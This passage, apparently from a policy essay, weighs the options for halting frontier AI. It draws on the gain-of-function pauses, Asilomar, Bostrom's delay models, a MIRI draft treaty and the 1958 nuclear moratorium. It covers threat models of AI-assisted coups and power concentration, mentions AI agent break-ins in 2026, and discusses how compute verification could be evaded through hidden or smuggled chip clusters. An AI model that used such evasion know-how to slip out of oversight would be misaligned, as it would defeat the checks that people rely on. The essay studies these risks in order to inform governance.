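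Other scientists welcomed the pause. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch thought it was long overdue, because an accident with an engineered virus could start a pandemic. Even Paul Duprex, a virologist who opposed it, was glad the government had set out a process with a time limit.

The pause lasted three years and two months. Francis Collins, then director of NIH, said it had stopped 21 projects, 10 of which later got exemptions (Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*). Most of the 11 that stayed blocked were on flu. When the pause ended, Duprex described colleagues whose work had been in limbo, a lot of time spent justifying research, and uncertainty about what the stalled experiments might have found (CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*).

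### What replaced it

In December 2017 the US health department replaced the pause with a review of each risky proposal by officials above the funding agency. They applied eight criteria, including whether the new pathogen was a credible source of a future pandemic and whether a safer method could answer the same question. Lipsitch called this a small step forward but saw a loophole. If researchers want to know whether one particular strain can easily evolve to spread between ferrets, only the dangerous experiment can answer that with certainty, so their proposal will always meet the criterion on safer methods.

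The reviewers handled four proposals in seven years. They approved two with changes, allowed only the less risky parts of a third, and rejected the fourth. The low number surprised people who had helped write the policy. In a survey that Epstein cites, 63 of 361 biosafety professionals said their institutions did research that might create pathogens of this kind. Either many of them misunderstood the definition or most of the research was escaping review, and he finds neither explanation reassuring.

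The reviews were also confidential. NIH (2019) defended this as a way to allow frank criticism of proposals, and pointed out that the public had been able to follow every step of the discussions during the pause. So secrecy can increase under a permanent system that officials designed slowly and in public, not only under a sudden order.

### Did the pause reduce danger?

The pause probably reduced danger slightly, because it blocked 11 projects for about three years, and viruses that were never made could not infect anyone. It even had some effect abroad, since the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier had to put bird flu studies on hold. But nobody can measure how many accidents it prevented, and the delay to work on MERS was a real drawback. The pause looks better if Lipsitch is right that such experiments had done almost nothing to prepare the world for pandemics, but virologists such as Kawaoka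 strongly disagree with him.

The pause legally bound only researchers who wanted federal money. A company or foundation could pay for the same experiments, and officials could only ask it to stop. A federal funding pause would be even weaker in AI, because frontier developers pay for their own training runs. It would mainly stop university researchers, including some who work on safety.

It was also hard to tell which research the pause covered. NIH was funding work at the Wuhan Institute of Virology that combined parts of different bat coronaviruses. In 2016 it held back the next instalment of the grant while it considered whether the pause applied, according to a letter published by Judicial Watch (2022). NIH decided that it did not, on condition that the scientists stop and report if a modified virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. NIH has since said that the project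 could not have produced the virus behind COVID-19, because the viruses it studied were too different genetically. Senators and health officials were still arguing in 2021 about whether the work had counted as gain-of-function. A limit on training compute has its own problems, but an inspector can check compliance without predicting the result of an experiment.

### The 2025 order

In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". The order covered work with any pathogen, while an earlier suspension had covered only three kinds of virus. NIH told grantees to identify such work themselves and prepare to halt it, but had not yet issued guidance on how to do so (NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025)). It later cut off such projects in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and suspended others (NIH (2025)).

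NIH's next step is the clearest case of compliance replacing judgement. Staff at its infectious disease institute had listed the projects that might fit the definition, then removed those they didn't consider dangerous. NIH publicly called this assessment inappropriate, and its deputy director, Matthew Memoli, ordered them to submit the full list for suspension (OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*). NIH may have been following the order correctly, since the order covered even potentially dangerous research, but it kept the people best able to identify dangerous projects from using their judgement.

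The campaign organisation Treatment Action Group counted more than 40 suspended awards, at least 22 of them related to tuberculosis, and Memoli flagged another 172. Tuberculosis is an odd main target for a policy aimed at catastrophic accidents, because it spreads slowly and is treatable. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2025) protested on behalf of 40 organisations that the suspensions were holding back treatments and tests.

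A permanent policy followed in July 2026. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) ends federal funding for research that could have serious consequences for society and produces any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily. Scientists must state in writing whether their proposals qualify. If an experiment unexpectedly produces a banned result, they must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. Scientists who fail to notice or report such a result can lose federal life science funding for up to five years. According to the policy, stopping all such research in the United States, including privately funded work, would need a new law.

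The 2025 suspensions stay in force until agencies set up the new review system. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (September 2026) reported that 40 projects were still suspended. It quotes the immunologist Gigi Gronvall, who believes the policy is meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research. Even Lipsitch, who had wanted tighter rules for years, said that agencies could apply the policy far too loosely or far too strictly.

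Both orders caught researchers by surprise, but the first did less damage. It named three kinds of virus, began a public review, and had an exemption process that freed almost half of the projects. The second, the June 2026 directive, named its two models clearly enough and left Anthropic free to apply for licences, but it came with no public review, and nobody had defined what would count as a fix. An AI halt could have a clear scope, a public review, and an exemption process even if it came without warning.

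### How a threat could make developers more careful

A credible threat of a stop also gives companies a strong reason to test models properly before release, because they could lose their best product if they release a dangerous one. After the June suspension, Anthropic promised government testers earlier access, which is some evidence that the threat worked, although the company was already cooperating voluntarily.

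For the threat to encourage honesty as well, the government has to give developers more reason to disclose dangers. It could lower b by promising not to ban a model over a danger that the developer reported and contained, and raise F by punishing concealment. The 2026 virus policy only punishes concealment, so a scientist who reports an unexpected result avoids the penalty but still has to stop the experiment.

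Clear rules could also protect employees who object. An engineer who wants to delay a launch has to argue with colleagues who are worried about a deadline and a competitor. If a published rule requires a test before release, the engineer can cite it, and the competitor has to run the test too. The virus policy goes further by requiring a named official at each institution to certify every funding application under penalty of law, which gives that official a good reason to listen to doubts. Staff at other companies can't cite a private letter sent to one company. Anthropic itself said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a legal process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

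### When scientists set the limits

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and colleagues publicly asked scientists to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they understood the hazards better. The following February, about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to restart most of the work with precautions matched to the risk of each experiment, and to keep postponing the most dangerous kinds. NIH issued guidelines in 1976 that bound the institutions it funded, and relaxed them as experience showed the risks were smaller than feared. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), which proposes replacing the guidelines, credits them with establishing the safety framework for much of today's research.

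Asilomar avoided several of the problems with sudden orders. The researchers who raised the alarm lost some months of work but helped write the rules, so they had little reason to regret speaking up. The limits also depended on expert judgement about particular experiments. But the participants were judging their own field, and they left biological weapons and most ethical questions off the agenda.

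The flu researchers' pause of 2012 shows how self-restraint can fall short. The scientists who had paused their work also decided when to resume it, and they resumed without convincing their critics. Less than two years later, the government imposed its own pause.

Leading AI developers would find it harder to keep to a voluntary agreement like the one biologists made at Asilomar in 1975, because they compete for enormous sums of money, whereas most of those biologists worked on public grants. The labs didn't stop after the 2023 open letter calling for a pause. AI researchers could probably still write better technical limits than officials acting in a hurry, but a government would have to make every company follow them.

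## Could a long halt create other existential risks?

A halt of a year or two would probably add little to other existential risks, as long as it covered the military as well as companies, but a halt of several decades could add a lot. Enforcing such a long halt might require surveillance that could support a permanent tyranny. A government that exempted itself could gain unmatched power, and humanity would stay exposed to other dangers that advanced AI might reduce.

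### Would enforcement lead to tyranny?

A permanent worldwide tyranny would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died. The philosopher Toby Ord calls it a "world in chains", in which a regime controls people through surveillance and indoctrination and has no enemies left to overthrow it, as *AI acceleration*, an essay in the newsletter Faster, Please!, explains. Matthew Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, argues that a lasting ban on advanced AI could lead to such a regime. (He is not the Barnett who wrote with Scher about extinction.) His argument runs roughly as follows:

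1. Training gets cheaper every year, so small groups will eventually be able to train dangerous models.
2. A country that broke the ban could become enormously rich, so some country would break it unless others could stop it.
3. A ban that lasted for decades would therefore need a world authority able to monitor small computers and suppress research into better methods.
4. That authority could do lasting harm to free institutions, or never give up its power.

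Nora Belrose doubts that governments could set up a worldwide pause, but thinks a successful one would unacceptably raise the risk of permanent tyranny.

The amount of monitoring a halt requires depends on how many chips a dangerous training run needs. In the earlier example, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 29,000 H100 chips today. The table extends that example to longer periods and a slower rate of progress.

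| Yearly gain from better methods | Chips needed after 3 years | Chips needed after 10 years | When one chip is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6× | 130 | Less than 1 | After about 6 years |
| 2.7× | 1,500 | 1 or 2 | After about 10 years |
| 1.5× | 8,600 | 500 | After about 25 years |

The lower rates are more relevant to a strict ban, because it would slow the search for better methods. But chips would also keep improving unless the ban covered them. Matthew Barnett calculates that even if a ban made computer hardware about ten times as expensive, ordinary progress might undo the increase within a decade.

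As long as a dangerous training run needs thousands of chips, inspectors only have to watch chip factories, large sales and big data centres. Governments already control enriched uranium in a broadly similar way without spying on everyone. As the number of chips needed falls, inspectors also have to check universities and small companies, and eventually anyone with a good computer. Matthew Barnett quotes Nick Bostrom's imagined example of what this might involve, in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send a constant feed to a computer, and officials review anything suspicious.

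The second premise is harder to judge. Matthew Barnett compares AI with tax havens, which persist because each haven profits from being one, although most governments would like to get rid of them. By contrast, the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere has held among its members for more than sixty years without a world government. But such tests are easy to detect and don't make a country rich, so a cheap, hidden training run would be more like a tax haven.

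A commenter on Matthew Barnett's essay argued that people and states would almost certainly give up a pause before they accepted totalitarian rule. Barnett replied that about 26% of people already live in closed autocracies. That shows autocracy is common, but not that a ban on AI would spread it worldwide. A ban that became too hard to enforce would more likely collapse than lead to global totalitarianism. The main exception is if an AI disaster frightened most people so much that they would accept almost any protection.

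Matthew Barnett would prefer a global police state to an AI catastrophe that was clearly imminent. In 2023 he thought the evidence for catastrophe was too weak, partly because GPT-4 behaved so well. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 make that reason less convincing. They don't affect his argument about enforcement, which is a good reason to oppose a decades-long ban but a weak reason to oppose a two-year limit on large data centres.

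### Would a halt concentrate power?

A halt could also help one government gain too much power, even without a world authority. An executive that takes control of AI development in an emergency may keep that control after the danger has passed. If the halt exempts the military, the executive also has the strongest AI systems, which could do work that soldiers, police and officials might refuse to do. A leader who wanted to stay in office illegally would then need far fewer people to cooperate.

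Emergency powers tend to last. In 1973 a US Senate committee found that four declared emergencies were still in force, the oldest from the banking crisis of 1933. Congress then made emergencies expire after a year unless the president renewed them, but renewal has become routine. Presidents have renewed the emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 for more than four decades. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015, kept it for almost two years, and then wrote some of the powers into ordinary law.

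Neither country became a dictatorship, and the Iran emergency mainly supports sanctions. So these cases show that governments are slow to give up emergency powers, but not that they usually use them to establish a dictatorship. Courts and legislatures can also limit how a president uses these powers. Control over AI might be more dangerous than control over sanctions, because a government could use AI to weaken those limits.

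Exempting the military from a halt would make these risks much worse. Bostrom warns in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that it could move AI work from civilian to military projects, with more emphasis on destructive uses, less democratic oversight, a higher risk of an AI-assisted coup, and perhaps less competent alignment research.

The Pentagon buys its frontier models from private companies, so an exemption would probably let one or two of them keep training for the military. If every other company stopped for two years, an exempt company would end up two years further ahead of its domestic competitors. If the fixed cap described earlier only slowed the others to 62% of normal speed, it would gain about nine months. The exempt company would also need the government's permission to keep training, so it would be much harder for it to refuse the Pentagon's demands, as Anthropic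 did in February.

Unrestrained development could concentrate power too. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, a company or country a few months ahead might gain an advantage that nobody could challenge. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* ended in either extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. In the group's sequel, *AI 2040*, the US and China make a deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan would force AI labs to be more open and would spread power across more companies and countries.

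*AI 2040* presents its recommended plan as a story, so it can't show that the plan would work. Even in the story, only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s, so most people can no longer pressure a government or an employer by striking. But it does describe a slowdown planned with serious attention to the concentration of power.

The comparison therefore depends on who is exempt. A halt that binds the military and every company could leave power more evenly spread than a race would. If the military is exempt, a halt could be worse than no halt, because it would remove the government's domestic competitors while letting its own systems keep improving. A halt ordered by the president is especially likely to include this exemption, because the president also commands the armed forces.

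### What would delay cost?

Bostrom's 2026 paper gives the most detailed version of the argument from delay:

1. About 170,000 people die every day, and humanity also faces dangers unrelated to AI.
2. A superintelligence that did what people wanted could cure most diseases, reverse ageing and reduce those other dangers.
3. Waiting gives researchers time to make superintelligence safer, but the gains eventually shrink.
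4. At some point, another year of waiting therefore costs more than it gains.

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an illness that will otherwise kill the patient. The paper considers only people who are alive today. In its simplest model, they can expect to live another 40 years on average without superintelligence. With it, they would have the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds forever, and could expect to live about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it immediately increases life expectancy when

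**(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 97%**

This threshold depends heavily on how much longer people would live. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

The choice in that model is between now and never. A second model asks how long to wait. People die at a rate of 2.5% a year until the launch, while safety research cuts the AI risk by a fixed fraction each year. The best waiting time, in years, is

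**t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]**

Here p₀ is the AI risk today, r is the rate at which it falls, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the AI risk is 20% and falls by a tenth every year, the best wait is only eight months, by which time the risk is just under 19%. Another year of research would cut it by a little less than two percentage points, but 2.5% of people would die during that year, and about four-fifths of them would otherwise have lived to benefit from a successful launch.

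Bostrom then assumes, more realistically, that safety research speeds up once researchers have the finished system to study. In one scenario, the risk falls by 70% a year for the first few months, 25% a year for the next year, and 5% a year for five years after that. The best pause is then about 16 months if the risk starts at 20% or 50%, and just over six years if it starts at 80% or more. Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly towards the technology and pause briefly before fully deploying it. On this view, an early halt uses up time that would be more valuable later.

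### Counting future generations

Bostrom had also planned to work out the best timing for minimising existential risk, but set that aside, according to a note at the top of the paper's forum version. In 2003 he had considered that question and reached a very different answer, that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. He reasoned that galaxies last for billions of years, so even a long delay would lose only a tiny part of what humanity could achieve, while extinction would lose all of it.

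That conclusion depends on strong assumptions. Matthew Barnett lists four: that value grows in proportion to resources, that future people can replace those alive now without moral loss, that our descendants will build an equally good civilisation however long they wait, and that the distant future counts as much as the present. The third seems especially doubtful, because human values might change over a million years, and someone who worries that AI will have slightly wrong values should worry about that too.

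Even if we accept all four, delay still has a cost, because other existential risks continue. Suppose that they run at 0.1% a year (an invented figure) and that a successful superintelligence would remove them. A ten-year pause then costs

**1 − 0.999^10 ≈ 1.0 percentage point**

The pause must cut AI risk by more than about one percentage point to be worthwhile. If AI risk is 20%, the exact threshold is 0.8 points, because in 20% of cases humanity would have been lost to AI anyway. The earlier inequality omits the risk added by delay, so it needs another term, D, on the right-hand side. In the earlier example, where AI risk starts at 20% and a halt removes at most 5 points on average, a ten-year delay could cancel up to a fifth of the benefit.

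*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) compares the two kinds of risk in the same way and finds that accepting an AI risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. The next table gives the best waiting time if AI risk falls by a tenth every year. The second column comes from Bostrom's model. The other two give the waiting time that is best for humanity's chance of survival alone, at different levels of other existential risk.

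| AI risk today | Counting only people alive now | Other existential risk of 0.1% a year | Other existential risk of 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | 16 years | No wait |
| 20% | 8 months | 29 years | 8 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 38 years | 17 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 42 years | 21 years |

The longer waits make sense only if safety research keeps cutting the risk by a tenth every year for decades, which is unlikely. If progress stalled after ten years, there would be little reason to continue the halt. Still, the table shows how two people who agree on every forecast can disagree about a long halt.

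Other ethical views also change the result. If people care less about years far in the future, the best wait usually gets longer, because the centuries of extra life that AI might bring count for less. Giving priority to the worst off favours a shorter wait, since old and sick people have the least time left. Someone quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* puts the chance of an outcome about as bad as extinction at 40%, and argues that at that level most moral theories would treat a temporary loss of AI's benefits as secondary.

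Existing AI may also make a long halt more dangerous. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes between state hazard, the danger from each month that a model is in use, and step hazard, the danger from building a stronger one. During a halt, the step hazard stops but the state hazard continues.

Gan's results nevertheless support a short delay. In one scenario, a developer first puts all its compute into safety research and then follows its original development path up to 12 months late. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, which far outweighs the 0.1 percentage points of risk that a year of delay adds in the earlier example. But these figures rest on the AI Futures Project's judgements, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk.

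### Objections to Bostrom's model

The mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom's model ignores future generations and what people want. Most people would be horrified to be offered a thousand-year life in exchange for a high chance of being killed in an AI disaster. Häggström argues in *Full speed ahead!* that developers should get the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence, and he criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent.

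Bostrom acknowledges leaving out future generations. The objection about consent is harder to answer, because changing the numbers would not resolve it. But it would also apply if a president stopped AI development for decades, because the people who died waiting for a cure would not have been asked either.

Yudkowsky and Soares, in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, call "now or never" a false choice. They also argue that delay causes no extra deaths if superintelligence would kill the same people anyway. Their disagreement with Bostrom is mostly about the size of the risk. His own model gives a wait of about 16 years if the risk starts at 99% and falls by a tenth each year.

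Yudkowsky and Soares add that gene therapy, cancer vaccines and narrower AI systems could save many lives without superintelligence, and that people who die in the meantime could have their brains preserved. Brain preservation is very speculative, but the point about medicine fits Bostrom's model. In the scenario where the best pause is about 16 months for a starting risk of 50%, it lengthens to more than six years if the death rate drops sharply when superintelligence becomes possible. A government could therefore make a long halt less harmful by paying for medical research.

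### What if a halt never ended?

A permanent ban would leave humanity to face every other danger without the help of advanced AI. If those dangers had a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, it would have only an even chance of surviving for about 690 years. At 1% a year, that falls to 69 years. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue more generally that technological stagnation is not safe once any risky technology exists. Technological progress can bring protective inventions, and richer societies are willing to pay more for safety. They find that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero and may well be high.

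This argument opposes permanent stagnation, not a pause on one dangerous technology while medicine and other fields advance. In a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), Trammell and Aschenbrenner also accept that faster growth can increase the total danger from new technology if hurried experiments are disproportionately risky. People who want to slow AI down think hurried frontier training is disproportionately risky.

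Few supporters of a halt want it to last forever, and Yudkowsky and Soares would consider it a great tragedy if humanity never built smarter minds. But temporary bans sometimes outlive their original purpose. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month nuclear moratorium that became part of a complete phase-out. The 1974 pause on DNA research and the 2014 pause on virus research did end. Matthew Barnett thinks that an AI pause would be extended by default, because nobody can prove that a new system is safe and a long pause makes the jump when it ends more frightening. In 2023 he estimated a 10% to 50% chance of restrictions that delay advanced AI by more than ten years, with no predictable end date.

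Bostrom describes another way AI development could be postponed endlessly. The people in charge at any given time may be healthy enough to wait a few more decades, and their successors may then make the same choice. Competition between countries would probably prevent this. A strictly enforced worldwide ban would remove that competition, so it would need an exit condition even more than a national halt does.

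## Would a treaty work better than an executive order?

A treaty would probably reduce existential risk more than an executive order if the United States and China both joined it and could check each other's compliance. But it could take years to negotiate, and governments can't yet verify some of what it would have to ban. An order can take effect within hours, but it does little to stop developers in other countries.

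### What would a treaty ban?

The most detailed proposal is a complete draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025). They concede that no government is ready to sign it and that its numbers are best guesses. Nobody knows how far developers can go before they create a superintelligence, so the draft would cap training well below today's frontier.

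The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council. At first they would be its only members, and both would have to approve every decision. In an emergency, a technical body could tighten the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. Other countries would have a strong reason to join, because members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to outsiders. Taiwan, where most of these chips come from, could accept inspectors without signing, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

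Treaty members would ban any training run above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre, and could use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. People could keep using existing models, but members would ban further training of them above 10^23 operations. The 10^24 limit is a hundredth of the threshold in President Biden's 2023 order, and would have ruled out DeepSeek-V3, a strong model of 2024.

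Each country would have 120 days to put every cluster of more than 16 H100 chips under monitoring at a declared site. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals. A cluster of that size would take a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. Owners would keep their chips and could use them to run existing models.

The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, help developers train across scattered clusters, or improve AI chips. Scher and colleagues dislike this part but consider it necessary. They assume that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by two-thirds every year. At that rate, in just over four years a run of 10^22 operations could achieve what takes 10^24 today. With the sixfold yearly gains used earlier, it would take about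 two and a half years. Anyone with 16 H100s could then take a week to train the kind of model the treaty was meant to prevent.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests a way to keep the threshold up to date. Regulators would test new models on a broad set of tasks, and could lower the threshold whenever one matched an older model's performance with less compute. The threshold would stay effective for longer, but regulators would still have to monitor ever smaller clusters.

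The research ban would be especially hard to carry out in the United States, because it would require members to stop people from publishing or teaching prohibited research. American courts have accepted since *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that a treaty can't override constitutional rights. A publication ban would probably fail as an executive order, so it would probably fail as part of a treaty too.

### Could the United States and China check each other?

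Inspectors would first have to find the chips that already exist. The largest data centres are easy to spot from their size, heat and power lines. A hundred thousand H100s draw about 70 megawatts before cooling. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find clusters of 10,000 chips, but are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect anything below 100 to be quite difficult to find.

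| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10^24 operations | When the authorities should have registered clusters of this size |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 4 months | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

The last row conflicts with the draft's own deadline of 120 days. More worryingly, a government that hid 1,000 chips could exceed the training limit in under two weeks. It would need more than three years to reach 10^26 operations with those chips, so one small hidden cluster would be a serious danger only if training methods had improved a lot. But there may be many such clusters. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

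New chips are easier to track. TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, another company makes the machines needed to print them, and two or three dominate the specialised memory. Inspectors could follow each AI chip from the factory to a declared data centre. China's growing chip industry makes this harder, but its factories are big and hard to hide.

Next, inspectors would have to tell whether the chips were training a new model or running an old one. They could watch power use and network traffic, or rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. With 2025 methods, chips had to exchange far more data when training a model than when running one, so slow cables between them could prevent large training runs. The difference is smaller in reinforcement learning, because a model spends much of its training time producing answers. If inspectors couldn't tell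 what a cluster was doing, its owner would have to switch it off.

Chips that could report their own location and workload would make all this less intrusive. Scher and colleagues expect secure versions to take two to five years to develop. In their 2025 assessment of the tools needed for a halt, Barnett and colleagues found that many older methods were ready but most of those built into chips were not.

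| Task | No technical obstacle | Needs significant work | No working prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding chips | Tracking shipments, inspecting data centres | Moving chips to declared sites | Chips that report their location |
| Checking their use | Controls at the data centre | Chips that can run models but not train them | Secure limits built into chips |
| Checking research | Tracking key researchers, spying, whistleblowers | Defining the banned research, monitoring researchers' computers | AI systems as auditors |

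A government might refuse to agree even if there is "no technical obstacle." The US military is unlikely to welcome Chinese inspectors. The draft proposes less intrusive checks for sensitive sites, but those are the sites where a rival would most suspect cheating.

Models have also advanced since Scher and colleagues wrote the draft. In August 2025 they thought existing models weren't obviously capable enough to do much AI research, so inspectors could concentrate on training. METR's review of Anthropic's models suggests that this may no longer be true. If so, inspectors would also have to check what models were working on, which Scher and colleagues warn might eventually become impossible.

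Research by humans is hard to check too. The leading companies employ roughly 5,000 technical staff, and perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. Governments could interview these people and track where they work. But a few researchers using ordinary computers might still escape notice, especially if their government helped them hide. Carlsmith thinks the surveillance needed to rule this out would be much scarier than monitoring chips. He still expects that, for at least a few years, a large coalition could be reasonably confident that nobody was building catastrophically dangerous AI, because frontier work depends so heavily on compute.

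The draft allows surprise inspections, with access within 24 hours, if one country suspects another. But the Council has to approve each inspection by consensus, so at first China and the United States could each veto inspections of their own sites, which is a serious weakness. Both countries would keep their own intelligence operations and could leave if they suspected cheating, but they might leave over a suspicion that nobody can test.

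### Yudkowsky's argument from law

Members would try to stop outsiders from building dangerous AI by withholding chips and imposing sanctions. If that failed, the draft treaty would let them sabotage, seize or bomb the hardware. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (Yudkowsky, 2026) defends the use of force by states but rejects violence by individuals.

He argues that a superintelligence could kill people on the other side of the planet, so a ban has to work everywhere. If a government ruined one AI company, its competitors would buy the chips it no longer needed. If the researcher about to make the next discovery died, somebody else would make a different one a few months later. Unlawful violence would therefore frighten people and lose public support without saving anyone.

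Law is different, in his view, because people can learn the rules and avoid punishment. Someone who pays their taxes knows they won't be arrested for tax evasion. He wants the force behind an AI ban to be equally "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided".

By this standard, the June 2026 directive was a poor way to stop AI. It applied to one company, which had no published rule it could have followed to avoid the order. A president could do better by setting one threshold for every American developer, but that order would still not work everywhere, as Yudkowsky's test requires. He made a similar objection to a proposed national ban on new data centres. The ban's supporters later added a rule against exporting AI chips to countries without similar regulations, which shows how a national measure can have some effect abroad.

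The argument is less convincing as a case against all partial measures. Yudkowsky thinks stopping part of the industry would only slightly postpone everyone's death, but someone who puts the risk at 20% and expects safety research to advance quickly may find a seven-month delay quite valuable.

Enforcement under the draft would probably also be unpredictable. Any member with "credible evidence" of a violation could attack, and the Council would review the attack afterwards. A government might not know what its rivals would consider credible. The draft asks members not to retaliate against a justified strike, but neither the United States nor China seems likely to accept a strike on its own data centres. The two countries could instead install switches that let each disable the other's chips, as Scher and colleagues suggest. Finke assumes that no such switches exist and concludes that a great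 power's main reason to comply would be its reputation.

Yudkowsky thinks clear warnings would make force less likely to be needed. If North Korea built a secret data centre, he says, the great powers should state plainly that they would destroy it with conventional weapons. He blames unclear warnings for Hitler's invasion of Poland in 1939 and Saddam Hussein's invasion of Kuwait in 1990. Those cases support his call for clear warnings, but they also show how badly leaders can misjudge a threat.

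### Who decides when the halt ends?

Finke's July 2026 paper looks at how an agreement to limit AI could end. None of the arms-control and environmental treaties it reviews says that the whole treaty ends once members reach a specific goal. The treaties mainly address what happens when a country wants to leave early.

Finke separates conditions for raising a compute limit from conditions for ending an agreement completely. A good condition should track the danger, be easy to verify, leave countries some control over their own affairs, and have worked before. These aims conflict. A fixed date is easy to verify but has little to do with the danger, while progress in safety tracks the danger better but is harder to verify. A period without AI accidents is a possible compromise, but someone who wanted the halt to continue could cause an accident.

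Finke would therefore postpone the choice. The compute limit would apply for five years, while a new organisation worked out what evidence should allow members to relax it. If members couldn't agree on its proposals, they could extend the limit for two years or let the agreement end. This would give researchers time to develop the missing test, but a country that wanted to resume training could refuse every proposal and extension. The draft treaty, by contrast, has no end date and the Council can loosen it only by consensus, so a country that was behind could prolong the halt to stop its rival from getting further ahead.

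The two plans also differ on withdrawal. Finke recommends four months' notice, in case a country outside the agreement starts to catch up. Scher and colleagues would require 12 months, during which the departing country would have to give up or destroy its large clusters. A longer notice period is safer if the main worry is that a member will leave and race. With 100,000 H100s, a departing member could reach 10^26 operations within two weeks. But a great power that has decided to race is unlikely to surrender its chips first, so the rule would mostly bind weaker countries.

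Carlsmith explains why rival countries would find it harder to approve the next step in AI development than to stop development. Within one country, a company can show its safety evidence to a regulator that doesn't build AI and keeps the company's secrets from competitors. There is no equally neutral regulator between countries. If the United States wanted approval for a new model, it might have to show its best methods to an international team with Chinese members. The methods could then leak to a secret Chinese project, which would make the rest of the halt more dangerous.

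The draft treaty would make such leaks almost certain, because the technical body would pass everything it learned to both governments. Leaks matter less while developers may use only approved methods, but they would be a major obstacle once developers needed approval for new ones. Carlsmith sees no good solution yet. The countries could share all their methods, but the leader would lose much of its advantage. They could agree never to restart, but then fewer countries might join. AI systems might one day check the evidence without revealing it, but each country would have to trust them.

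An executive halt largely avoids this problem, because one government decides when its own companies can restart and doesn't have to ask a rival. However, it can make that decision without good evidence.

### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958

In 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons, though no treaty required them to. The Soviet Union announced a suspension in March, just after finishing a series of tests. In August, President Eisenhower offered to stop for a year from 31 October, when talks on a test ban were due to begin, and Britain made a similar offer. The Soviet Union resumed testing that autumn and continued until early November, when the halt by all three countries began.

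The moratorium was weak from the start. At the end of 1959, Eisenhower declared that the United States was free to resume testing but promised to give notice first. France had never joined and tested its first bomb in February 1960. In August 1961, during the Berlin crisis, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it exploded a bomb within two days. It carried out more than 50 tests by early November, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. A series on that scale takes months to prepare, so Soviet scientists must have been preparing during the moratorium.

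An AI halt could end the same way, with one side ready to start large training runs on the first day. Still, the moratorium lasted about 34 months, longer than the two-year AI halt considered here. Parallel orders by two governments can therefore buy useful time, at least when each side can see whether the other has stopped. Large nuclear tests were easy to detect, but a rival could hide at least some AI work.

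Talks on a nuclear test ban treaty stalled over small underground tests, which were hard to tell apart from earthquakes. By early 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union would accept two or three. That summer the two sides gave up on banning underground tests and agreed within two weeks to ban all others. The Limited Test Ban Treaty has held among its members, but the United States carried out more nuclear tests after it than before.

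An AI treaty modelled on this success would ban what inspectors can see, such as large training runs, and leave research alone. It would be much easier to agree on than the MIRI draft. But research could continue, as underground testing did. If methods kept improving sixfold a year, a fixed limit on training would slow AI progress only to 62% of its normal speed, as in the earlier example.

The closest nuclear equivalent to a compute threshold is the 150-kiloton limit on underground tests that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to in 1974. They found it harder to agree on how to measure explosions, and didn't ratify the treaty until 1990, after they had settled on better methods.

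### Nixon and biological weapons

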